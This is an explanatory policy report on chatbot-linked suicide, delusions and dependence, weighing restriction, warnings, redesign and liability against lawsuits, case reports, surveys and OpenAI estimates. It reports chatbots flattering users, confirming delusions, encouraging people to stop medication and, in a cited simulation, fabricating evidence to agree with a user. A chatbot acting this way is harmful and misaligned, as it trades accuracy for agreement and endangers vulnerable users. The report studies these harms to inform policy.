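# Restricting vulnerable users or redesigning chatbots: policy responses to psychological harm

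## The reported harms and the four main policy responses

Many people now use chatbots for company and emotional support as well as for information. Some users have died by suicide, become delusional or attacked other people after long periods of use. Bereaved families in the United States began suing chatbot companies in 2024, and state governments have since sued too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on a single day in October 2026 against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Florida had already sued in June. Lawmakers and courts face a choice between limiting who may use chatbots and making companies either change them or pay for the injuries they cause.

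Much of the debate concerns companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Replika and Character.AI market themselves this way. General assistants such as ChatGPT can also qualify, as California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes in *SB 1119* (2026), its analysis of a bill on children and chatbots. The committee cites a finding that roughly half of American teenagers use companion chatbots, 24% of them at least weekly and 11% daily. The advocacy group Common Sense Media gives higher numbers in a letter reprinted in *AB 1064* (2025), the analysis of an earlier California bill. According to the letter, nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried an AI companion by May 2025, and about a third used one for social or relational purposes. Both sets of figures imply millions of users, and the gap between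 them probably comes from what each survey counted as a companion and as regular use.

### Why a chatbot agrees, and why it can feel like a friend

A chatbot runs on a language model, which is first trained to predict text. Given an unfinished passage, the model guesses the next word or piece of a word. When the guess is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal connections to make the next guess slightly better. After training on trillions of words, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a conversation. This stage of training rewards likely continuations, whether or not they are true.

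A second stage turns the text predictor into an assistant. People rate the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kinds of answer that were rated highly. These ratings are an imperfect measure of quality because people tend to like being agreed with, so the model learns to agree even when agreement is unwarranted. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. It can arise without any engineer intending it, but developers have a commercial reason to leave it in place. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out that users trust a flattering chatbot more and want to use it again.

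The problem became public in spring 2025, when OpenAI withdrew part of an update to GPT-4o, the model then running ChatGPT, four days after releasing it. When one user wrote about stopping medication and starting a spiritual awakening, the chatbot expressed pride and congratulated them, in a reply that *AB 1064* reprints.

Memory, a human-like persona and long conversations help turn a chatbot's agreeableness into a relationship with the user. The company's software stores details about the user and feeds them back to the model later, so the replies seem to come from someone who knows the person. The persona may be a named character with a face or simply a habit of writing "I understand" and "I'm here for you". Length matters because the model composes each reply from the conversation so far, including the user's fears and beliefs. An agreeable reply strengthens a belief, the user expresses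 it more firmly in the next message, and the model then has more to agree with. Dohnány and colleagues, whom the committee quotes, call the result an "echo chamber of one".

Safeguards can also become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its chatbot might correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

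Research that the committee quotes suggests that people often find a chatbot's attention meaningful even though they know, when they stop to think, that it isn't a person. The psychologist Johanna Löchner told the German broadcaster DW that young people are especially susceptible.

### Three kinds of harm

Suicide and self-harm are the most serious reported harms and the subject of most lawsuits. Plaintiffs usually allege that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal person, gave them dangerous information or failed to direct them to help.

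Chatbot-linked delusions are delusions that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Patients have come to believe that they had made a scientific breakthrough, uncovered a government conspiracy or contacted the dead. The press often writes of "AI psychosis", but no such diagnosis exists, and the psychiatrists treating these patients have not said that chatbots cause the illness. A person who is becoming psychotic may simply talk to a chatbot a great deal. Even then, the chatbot could contribute. In one account repeated in *AB 1064*, a woman whose schizophrenia had been controlled by medication for years stopped taking it after ChatGPT, according to her sister, assured her that she was not schizophrenic.

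Emotional dependence is harder to identify. It means relying on a chatbot so strongly that it displaces relationships with other people or makes stopping painful. Heavy use alone does not establish dependence, because many users get comfort from a chatbot during illness, grief or isolation while keeping their human relationships.

The three harms can occur together, but they pose different problems for an operator (the company that makes a chatbot available). A message about suicide often contains words that software can recognise. A message that expresses a delusion may look like an ordinary question about a printer or a neighbour, and a dependent relationship may not include any alarming messages.

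### Setzer, Raine and Soelberg

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee, she alleges that a chatbot engaged her son in sexual roleplay, posed as his romantic partner and presented itself as a licensed psychotherapist. She says that when he confided suicidal thoughts, it never urged him to talk to a human, and that the service had no way to alert an adult.

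In one published exchange, the character, modelled on a figure from the series *Game of Thrones*, did object when Sewell mentioned suicide. But it stayed in role as a lover who could not bear to lose him, whereas a crisis response would have dropped the fiction. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law allege that a character told Sewell to "come home" to it immediately before his death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which the family had also sued, agreed in principle to settle this and several similar cases. The filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026), and Garcia's account has not been tested at trial.

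Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and anxiety. His parents allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that by March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it, and that it validated his suicidal thinking, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family see his distress. He died in April 2025. His father, Matthew Raine, told the Senate subcommittee in his *Written Testimony* (2025) that the family had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool and had no idea he was suicidal.

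OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI states that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used it. He also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to a passage quoted in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the family's original complaint quoted selected parts of chats that need more context.

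Both sides agree that ChatGPT provided hotline information, but Matthew Raine objects that it kept engaging afterwards. Counting these referrals is not enough to determine whether the conversation around them was safe.

Police said that in August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, aged 83, and then himself. More evidence is public than in most cases because Soelberg had posted hours of video of himself scrolling through his chats with ChatGPT. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, report that ChatGPT told him he was not mentally ill, agreed that people were conspiring against him and supported his belief that his mother was watching him. The published chats contain no specific discussion of him killing himself or his mother.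 Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT taught him to trust nobody else and never suggested that he see a mental health professional. It also alleges that he was already unstable, and that OpenAI has refused to hand over the full chat history. OpenAI's initial statement expressed sympathy and did not address the merits of the allegations.

Soelberg's estate has sued separately. In April 2026, a federal judge let that case continue alongside the one for his mother (*OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, The Answer San Diego). The Raine and Soelberg suits both concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced with GPT-5 in August 2025.

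### Four responses, and what each would have changed

**Restriction** limits who may use a chatbot, or one of its features, according to age, mental health or another personal trait. An enforceable ban on under-18s would have kept Sewell off Character.AI, which his mother says the company marketed as safe from the age of 12. A ban that covered ChatGPT would have kept Adam off it, but he would also have lost its help with homework. If the ban covered only purpose-built companion apps, he could still have used ChatGPT. Age rules would not have excluded Soelberg, who was 56. To exclude him, an operator would have needed some way of learning that he was unwell. The federal complaint mentions a divorce and a struggle with alcohol earlier in his life, but many people with that history never become delusional.

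**Warning** gives people information and leaves the decision to them. California's SB 243, a 2025 law, requires operators to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Adam's case gives some reason to doubt messages like these, since by OpenAI's own count he received more than 100 referrals to help. Soelberg believed that he had "awakened" ChatGPT into consciousness, and a notice that it was software would have contradicted what it had told him for months. An alert to Adam's parents might have done more, since it would have told them what they say they did not know. Adams, Soelberg's mother, never used ChatGPT, so a notice on her son's screen would not have reached her.

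**Required design changes**, or redesign, alter how a chatbot behaves or is configured, either for everyone or for a group. Character.AI could have made its characters refuse romance with a minor and drop their roles at any mention of suicide. The last messages would have been harder to catch, because "come home" seems harmless unless the software considers the earlier conversation.

The change Adam's parents describe is partly a return to an older rule. They allege that until May 2024 OpenAI's guidelines called for outright refusal of self-harm content, and that the company then told the model to give users a space "to feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation. They add that ChatGPT already refuses requests for copyrighted text, which suggests that firm refusal was technically possible, though not necessarily that it is good for a suicidal person.

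Redesign is also the response that best fits Soelberg's case. A chatbot designed not to confirm users' suspicions of plots against them would not have confirmed his, without anyone needing to know his medical history. This might not have saved his mother, since his suspicions could have grown without the chatbot's encouragement.

**A duty of care or liability** does not require any particular feature. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Product liability makes a company pay for injuries from a defective product, including one whose design is unreasonably dangerous. Both give a company a financial reason to look for dangers before release, though neither would have interrupted a conversation in progress. This incentive exists only if the company expects to be sued. Garcia describes herself as the first person in the country to bring a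 wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide, so that expectation may have been weak while Sewell was alive.

The case for liability is stronger now. After the lawsuits began, Character.AI announced a ban on under-18s, and OpenAI said it would let parents link their accounts to a teenager's and receive alerts about acute distress. The timing is consistent with the view that legal pressure works, although the companies also faced bad publicity and new legislation. Liability is also the only one of the four policy responses that offers compensation to the family of someone like Adams, who was never a user.

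### Where the responses run together

Garcia asked Congress to require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols, to ban chatbots from sending romantic messages to children, and to preserve product liability law. Few people working on the problem want only one response, and adopting one tends to lead to another.

A teenage mode changes the product, but an operator can apply it only after working out which users are children. That requires age assurance, meaning any method of establishing a user's age or age range. California's SB 1119, as amended in June 2026, would have switched off a chatbot's memory of past conversations for children unless a parent consented, and limited children to one hour per conversation and two hours a day. The effect on adults depends on the wording of the legal test. AB 1064, the earlier California bill, would at first have protected only users whom the operator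 actually knew to be children. From January 2027 it would have protected everyone whom the operator had not reasonably determined to be an adult, so adults would have had to show their age in some way to get the ordinary product.

Product rules can also exclude users. AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2025, writing that it might unintentionally lead to "a total ban" on minors' use of these products. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had made the same argument, using weight-loss advice as an example. Ordinary advice can encourage disordered eating in a user with an eating disorder, and the model has no information about the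 disorder unless the user mentions it. A company that could not rule out such an answer would find it safest to exclude every minor.

The bill's list of forbidden behaviours was short and aimed at the worst conduct, as its defenders could point out. But the test was whether a chatbot was capable of those behaviours, however rarely it showed them, and almost no general assistant could pass with certainty. The governor's worry was therefore reasonable for products like ChatGPT. Companies can also exclude users without such a law, as Character.AI did when it shut out under-18s while the lawsuits against it were still pending.

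## What "vulnerable" means and who has been harmed

A rule that keeps some people away from chatbots has to define who they are, and most proposals use the word "vulnerable". It can mean that a person belongs to a certain group, has a lasting trait, is in a temporary state, or has a weakness common to all people. The meaning matters because the reported victims include children, long-term psychiatric patients, and adults who seemed well a few weeks earlier.

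### Four meanings of the word

Vulnerability is easiest to write into law when it is defined by membership of a group. Age limits define it this way, since a date of birth establishes who is a child. But the group is a proxy for traits that are harder to measure, such as inexperience or impulsiveness, which vary a lot among teenagers and don't disappear at 18.

A lasting vulnerability is an individual's persistently raised susceptibility to harm, for example because of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. A rule excluding people with those diagnoses would depend on this kind of vulnerability. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, considers them risky for anyone with a severe mental illness of this kind. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he urges caution and wants clinicians to discuss chatbots with their patients, which falls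 short of a ban.

Some vulnerability is temporary. Someone who has used a chatbot safely for a year may no longer be able to after a bereavement, several nights without sleep or the start of a manic episode. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, usually without a single tipping point. Checking people's medical history when they open an account would not detect such a change. Safeguards that respond to the current conversation, such as a crisis referral or an enforced pause late at night, suit temporary vulnerability better.

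In *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008), the legal theorist Martha Albertson Fineman argues that everyone is vulnerable, because anyone can fall ill, be injured or come to depend on others, and that the law is wrong to treat the independent adult as the normal case. People differ in their resources for coping, but those resources come largely from institutions such as families, schools and employers, so Fineman wants the state to make sure that institutions provide them fairly. Applied to chatbots, her view favours changing the product for all users, since anyone can enjoy flattery or mistake fluent text for understanding. A common objection is that treating everyone as vulnerable gives little guidance on whom to help first, for example when an operator can afford to have staff review only some alarming conversations.

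In *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability* (2009), which is about the ethics of medical research, the philosopher Florencia Luna objects to lists of vulnerable populations because they put a permanent label on everyone in the group. She proposes thinking of vulnerability as layers that depend on a person's circumstances, so a change in circumstances can remove one layer and leave the rest. For example, a woman is not vulnerable merely because she is a woman, but she acquires a layer of vulnerability if she lives in a country that does not respect reproductive rights, and another if she is poor. A chatbot user might likewise have one layer from depression, another from isolation and a third from lack of sleep, with a flattering product as part of the circumstances. This account fits the clinical cases well, but it is hard to turn into an eligibility rule because it provides no list of people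 to exclude.

The European Union's AI Act mixes these meanings. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or group "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The prohibition applies when a system, by design or not, materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It limits what companies may offer but leaves vulnerable people free to use chatbots.

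The Act's list of characteristics is closed. Its definition of disability comes from a 2019 accessibility directive, which refers to long-term impairments. Schizophrenia could qualify, but a bereavement, a sleepless week or a first manic episode probably would not. An operator could also argue that a chatbot that flatters everyone does not exploit anyone's vulnerability in particular. Article 5(1)(a) protects people regardless of their characteristics, but only against subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.

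Warnings depend on users being able to understand information and act on it. People with the ordinary tendency to treat software as a person can plausibly do this, but someone who is already delusional is much less likely to. A court applying a duty of care does not have to adopt one definition of vulnerability, because the duty depends on what harm a company should have foreseen, and to whom. Evidence about who suffers harm therefore matters even where no statute mentions vulnerable users.

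### Evidence from psychiatric patients

The most systematic search of medical records comes from Denmark, where Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 people who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. According to Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026), they looked for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", along with misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. These terms appeared in 181 of more than ten million notes, concerning 126 patients. Two of the researchers read those notes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

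They judged that 38 patients had experienced potentially harmful consequences. The most common problems were delusions (eleven patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The median age of the 38 was 28.

The 38 cases among 54,000 patients cannot be used to calculate a risk, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. The search could find only patients who mentioned them and whose clinician wrote it down. Østergaard calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg", and the true number among these patients is probably higher. The notes also cannot establish that a chatbot made anyone worse, since an ill patient might have deteriorated anyway. The same search found 32 patients using chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness. The study cannot show that psychiatric patients are more vulnerable than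 other people, because it included only psychiatric patients.

Aarhus University reports a clear rise over time in the number of clinicians' notes describing potentially harmful chatbot use. Some increase was to be expected as more patients began using chatbots, and press coverage may have made clinicians more likely to mention them.

A ban based on an existing diagnosis would protect most victims only if most of them already had one. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first psychotic episode. If other hospitals see the same pattern, most such patients would have had no diagnosis of psychosis for an operator to check when they began using the chatbot, though they might have had other diagnoses. The 61% figure covers only people who had already become ill, so it does not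 measure a user's risk of becoming ill. It also needs to be compared with the share of first episodes among all the centre's psychotic patients, because a hospital that treats many newly ill people will see many first episodes whatever the cause.

Individual case reports give more detail about what made patients susceptible. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists published reports together with each patient's earlier vulnerability. A 19-year-old man in a first psychotic episode, who was socially anxious and isolated, came to see a chatbot he called Noah as the only one who understood him. The chatbot supported his fear of medication, and he stopped taking it. A 41-year-old with a history of drug-induced psychosis became paranoid after working long hours with AI tools and sleeping little. Three other patients, aged 14,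 17 and 30, were autistic.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after heavy use of several drugs. A chatbot then supported his delusions, but his clinicians did not consider it the main cause.

Abesadze and colleagues write that they examined 35 cases, but that total is misleading because it includes several reviews and opinion pieces and counts the whole Danish study as one case. One case, a 56-year-old man whose persecutory delusions ended in a homicide and suicide, appears to be Soelberg, whose story is also in the newspapers and the courts. Adding such lists together would therefore count some people twice.

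The column for earlier vulnerability also needs careful reading because it defines the term broadly. For a survey of Chinese university students, it includes "young adulthood" and "university setting". Almost any patient would count as vulnerable by that standard, so knowing that victims were vulnerable is little help in deciding whom to protect.

### Evidence from newspapers and lawsuits

News reports cover people who never reached a psychiatric service, but journalists choose whom to write about. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched Google News for reports of specific people whose mental health deteriorated around the time they were using a chatbot. They found 71 English and French articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about 36 cases.

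Their percentages are shares of articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered has ten times the weight of a death that one newspaper covered. Thirty-five articles were about adults under 65, and 21 were about minors. Among articles with enough information, 19 of the 21 about minors reported a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults.

This does not mean that chatbots are more deadly for teenagers. Families are more likely to sue after a death than after a hospital stay, and lawsuits attract reporters. Of the 45 articles for which Chung and colleagues recorded whether there was legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. A teenager who became delusional and recovered might never appear in the news. The 19 articles about deaths could also concern only a few teenagers.

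The articles contain even less information about earlier mental illness. Twelve explicitly reported a psychiatric history, four implied one, eight denied one, and the other 47 gave no usable information. Only four acknowledged another possible explanation for what had happened. Chung and colleagues conclude that the press portrays the harm as falling especially on adolescents and people already struggling with their mental health. Their counts give little support to the part about mental health, since two-thirds of the articles left the person's history unknown.

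The lawsuits against OpenAI at least include ages. In November 2025, lawyers for seven sets of plaintiffs asked the California courts to handle their suits together with the one by Adam Raine's parents, and a judge agreed in February 2026. The lawyers' motion, which accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), describes five wrongful-death suits over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. It lists one of the five people, Joshua Enneking, as 26 in one passage and 32 in another. The three plaintiffs suing over their own injuries were 30, 32 and 48.

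A ban on under-18s would therefore have covered two of the eight people. Lawyers select their clients, so we can't infer that a quarter of all victims are children. Still, the list shows that any age limit would miss many of the alleged injuries.

The motion is less useful as evidence about mental health. It attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight people in nearly identical words, and no court has yet decided whether ChatGPT injured them. All eight suits concern GPT-4o and harms from April 2025 onwards, so they cannot show how often newer models harm users.

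### Evidence from surveys and from OpenAI

A survey can include people who have not been harmed, which allows comparison. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports on a survey of about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25, recruited in July 2025 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Participants filled in a questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing they were. Those who scored 20 or more formed the elevated-risk group.

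Both groups were equally likely to have tried generative AI. But 22.0% of the users with elevated scores used a chatbot several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the others. They were also more likely to give it a human role:

| Users who saw AI as a | Elevated score (241 users) | Low score (605 users) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 113 (46.9%) | 202 (33.4%) | 1.76 |
| Friend | 122 (50.6%) | 175 (28.9%) | 2.52 |
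| Romantic partner | 16 (6.6%) | 16 (2.6%) | 2.62 |
| Therapist | 112 (46.5%) | 133 (22.0%) | 3.08 |

The odds of an answer are the number of people who gave it divided by the number who did not. In the elevated group, 112 people saw AI as a therapist and 129 did not, so the odds were 0.87. In the low group, 133 did and 472 did not, so the odds were 0.28. Dividing 0.87 by 0.28 gives an odds ratio of about 3.1. As a percentage of each group, the answer was about twice as common in the elevated group, not three times.

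More people with low scores than with high scores saw AI as a therapist, friend or companion, because the low-score group was much larger. A safeguard that applied only to the high-score group would miss most of the young adults who see AI this way, though most of those it missed may not need protection.

Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. In the elevated group, 17.0% agreed that "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me", compared with 3.1% in the low group. Between 13.3% and 30.7% of the elevated group agreed with each statement. The highest figure was for the statement that AI is fundamentally an attempt by powerful people to control the world, which 14.7% of the low group also accepted. A person could hold that view as a political opinion, so agreeing with it is weak evidence of a delusion.

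Participants also answered the survey only once, so it cannot show whether odd beliefs lead people to chatbots, chatbots encourage odd beliefs, or something else causes both. The questionnaire about unusual experiences partly overlaps with the statements about AI, so some association between the two would appear automatically. A high score on the questionnaire is only a reason for a clinician to look more closely. In this sample, 28% of participants scored high, and most of them will never develop a psychotic disorder.

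OpenAI has far more data than any survey. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group would be roughly 560,000 people and the other two 1.2 million each. The categories overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

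These figures could be too high or too low. OpenAI warns that its software will flag some people wrongly if it is to find a useful share of the real cases, as with any screening for a rare condition. The software also misses people whose messages give no clear sign of illness. The number of people affected over a year would be much larger than the weekly figure if different users are in crisis each week.

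The estimates also lack a baseline. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will tell a chatbot about it. OpenAI's percentages therefore don't measure how many people ChatGPT made worse. They do show that it regularly talks to very large numbers of people in serious trouble, which is reason enough to care about how it responds.

Newer figures would be valuable because the models and the number of users have changed. But Diel, Torous and colleagues still relied on the October 2025 estimates in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (August 2026), and pointed out that nobody outside the company had verified them.

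### Two patients with no earlier psychosis

Patients who had never been psychotic before are the hardest cases for any policy aimed at people with a known illness. *“You’re Not Crazy”* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work and had never been psychotic or manic. However, she was taking an antidepressant for depression and anxiety and a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and she had just lost 36 hours of sleep while on call.

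Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. She asked GPT-4o whether he had left behind an AI version of himself and kept asking through another sleepless night. The chatbot warned at first that it could never replace him, but later it described "digital resurrection tools" and reassured her, "You're not crazy." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with her brother. The delusions disappeared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

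Three months after a psychiatrist stopped her antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant, she lost sleep while travelling and became delusional again. By then ChatGPT was running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues judge that these delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Her other risk factors may therefore have been enough to cause a psychosis by themselves, at least after a first episode. It is unclear whether they would have been enough the first time, and Pierre and colleagues concluded from the chat logs that the chatbot had helped to form the original delusions.

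A Danish man in his twenties had none of her medical risk factors. Neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness, and he took no medication or illegal drugs. He had a girlfriend, friends and a close family, but he was under strain. He was finishing a master's thesis, a near relative was dying, both his parents had recently learned that they were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising.

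He had used ChatGPT for routine tasks until he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. Over eight weeks of intense use he became manic. He came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market, and ChatGPT consistently confirmed these beliefs. After he contacted several prominent politicians, his family took him to a psychiatric emergency department. He went home on the fifth day, never took the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed, and seven months later was free of symptoms and working full time.

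The man is certain that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree, though they accept that they cannot know. But a first manic episode often comes in early adulthood and can happen to people with no family history. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, but his family remembered that he was elated and sleeping less when the change began. Mania may already have been starting then, and it could have driven his heavy use of ChatGPT as well as resulting from it.

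A rule excluding people with a known psychotic disorder would have excluded neither patient. To exclude the woman, a rule would have had to cover depression or attention-deficit disorder, which would also have excluded the many people with those diagnoses who use chatbots without trouble. No medical record would have justified excluding the man. On Luna's account he had layers of vulnerability, but illness in the family and a looming deadline are too common to help decide who may have an account. Software that detected warning signs within the conversation might have helped both patients, as might a chatbot that had declined to support their beliefs in the first place.

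The man's case also shows how easily a chatbot's involvement can go unrecorded. He mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but staff didn't ask him more about it. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrists recognised ChatGPT's part in his illness only after that.

In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a person's existing vulnerability, the way they use the chatbot and the chatbot's own tendencies combine to raise the risk of delusions, and that none of these has to be sufficient alone. This could explain both patients' illnesses. If they are right, the person and the product can both contribute to the illness, and reducing the product's contribution could prevent some cases even where the patient's vulnerability was essential.

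### Heavy use, dependence and the missing comparison

Researchers have studied emotional dependence much more than delusions. Of the 119 articles that Diel and colleagues found on chatbots and mental health harm, 36 dealt with dependence and only seven with AI psychosis. Studies repeatedly find that people who report dependent use also report more symptoms of mental illness. Abesadze and colleagues report that in the survey of 1,004 Chinese students, moderate-to-severe depression was more common among chatbot users than among non-users. But depressed people have reasons to seek out a chatbot that is always available, so such associations could exist whether chatbots cause harm, give relief, or do neither.

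An experiment can separate these possibilities if researchers control the suspected cause. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) introduces the best-known attempt, a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab with nearly 1,000 participants. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end of the trial.

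However, participants decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum, so the trial is good evidence about voice and text, but its finding about heavy use is only a correlation. To test heavy use directly, researchers would have to assign some people to cut down and compare them with people who carried on as before. The trial was also far too small and short to detect an effect on something as rare as a first psychosis.

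None of these studies compares how often the rarer harms develop in chatbot users and in otherwise similar people who do not use chatbots, so coincidence is difficult to rule out. Buck and Maheux point out that people at the age of highest risk for a first psychotic disorder are also among the most eager adopters of generative AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in every 100,000 young adults develop a first psychosis each year. Among 50 million young users, 10,000 would become psychotic each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would discuss their delusions with a chatbot. If chatbots raised the rate by a tenth, there would be 1,000 more patients a year. That would be a serious public health problem, but their chat logs might look much like those of the other 10,000.

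Shah and Morrin call for long-term studies of whole populations to find out how common these harms are. Researchers would need to start following people before symptoms appear, record when and how much they use chatbots, and account for earlier illness, drug use and sleep. The studies would depend on access to usage records held by chatbot operators and diagnoses held by health services.

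## What the chatbot contributes to the harm

When someone becomes deluded during months of chatbot use, the chatbot may have caused the illness, worsened one that had already begun, or merely featured in the delusions, as a radio or a neighbour might have. The case for redesigning chatbots is strong if they cause or worsen illness, but if they only feature in the delusions, a redesign would leave the patient just as ill.

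A comparison between users and similar non-users, which is still missing, could show whether chatbots cause psychosis. A change in the number of new cases after a company altered its model could also show this. It is easier to show that a chatbot made an existing illness worse. That requires a record of the person's condition before heavy use began, and symptoms that worsen with use and ease without it. If the chatbot only features in the delusions, taking it away should change their content but not their severity or duration.

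Researchers cannot distinguish between these possibilities from chat logs alone, because two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* therefore proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they feel and whether they would consider evidence against their belief, then recording how they sleep. It also proposes linking donated transcripts to health records and running supervised experiments that vary how sycophantic a chatbot is.

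The case of the 19-year-old who called his chatbot Noah comes close to the pattern in which a chatbot worsens an existing illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports that he already believed online media were sending him coded messages when he entered a programme for first-episode psychosis, and that his long evenings with Noah came later. When his doctors learned that Noah was encouraging him to skip doses of his antipsychotic, they switched him to long-acting injections. He also cut down his chatbot use and joined a support group, and his delusions weakened over about three months. Because he made these changes at the same time as the switch to injections, nobody can tell how much the chatbot mattered, but a chatbot could plausibly worsen an illness by encouraging someone to skip medication.

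### The feedback loop

The main hypothesis is that a chatbot could worsen or even start a delusion through a feedback loop, in which each agreeable reply makes the user more confident and their next message bolder. Dohnány and colleagues compare this to *folie à deux*, a condition in which two people who are close come to share a delusion. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) adds that chatbots mirror the user's language and produce endless material tailored to that user.

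It would be natural to assume that only a careless or unwell person could fall into such a loop. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested that assumption by simulating a user who reasons perfectly. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the simulation they are, and she starts with no view either way. Each round of conversation has four steps:

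1. She voices one of the two opinions. The more strongly she believes it, the more likely she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot obtains two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes something up if necessary.
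4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

Suppose she says that vaccines worry her, and the chatbot replies with a report of a severe reaction. She knows that such evidence would turn up with probability 0.6 if vaccines were dangerous and 0.4 if they were safe. Her belief that they are dangerous was 0.5, so it becomes

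(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

In the next round she has a 60% chance of voicing the same worry, and if she does, a fully sycophantic chatbot will support it again. A second such reply raises her confidence to 69%. Each one multiplies the odds by 1.5, so twelve in a row take her from even odds to more than 99% confidence in something false. She does the arithmetic correctly but wrongly treats the replies as a fair sample of the evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also identifies this error as the way a sycophantic chatbot could mislead a rational person.

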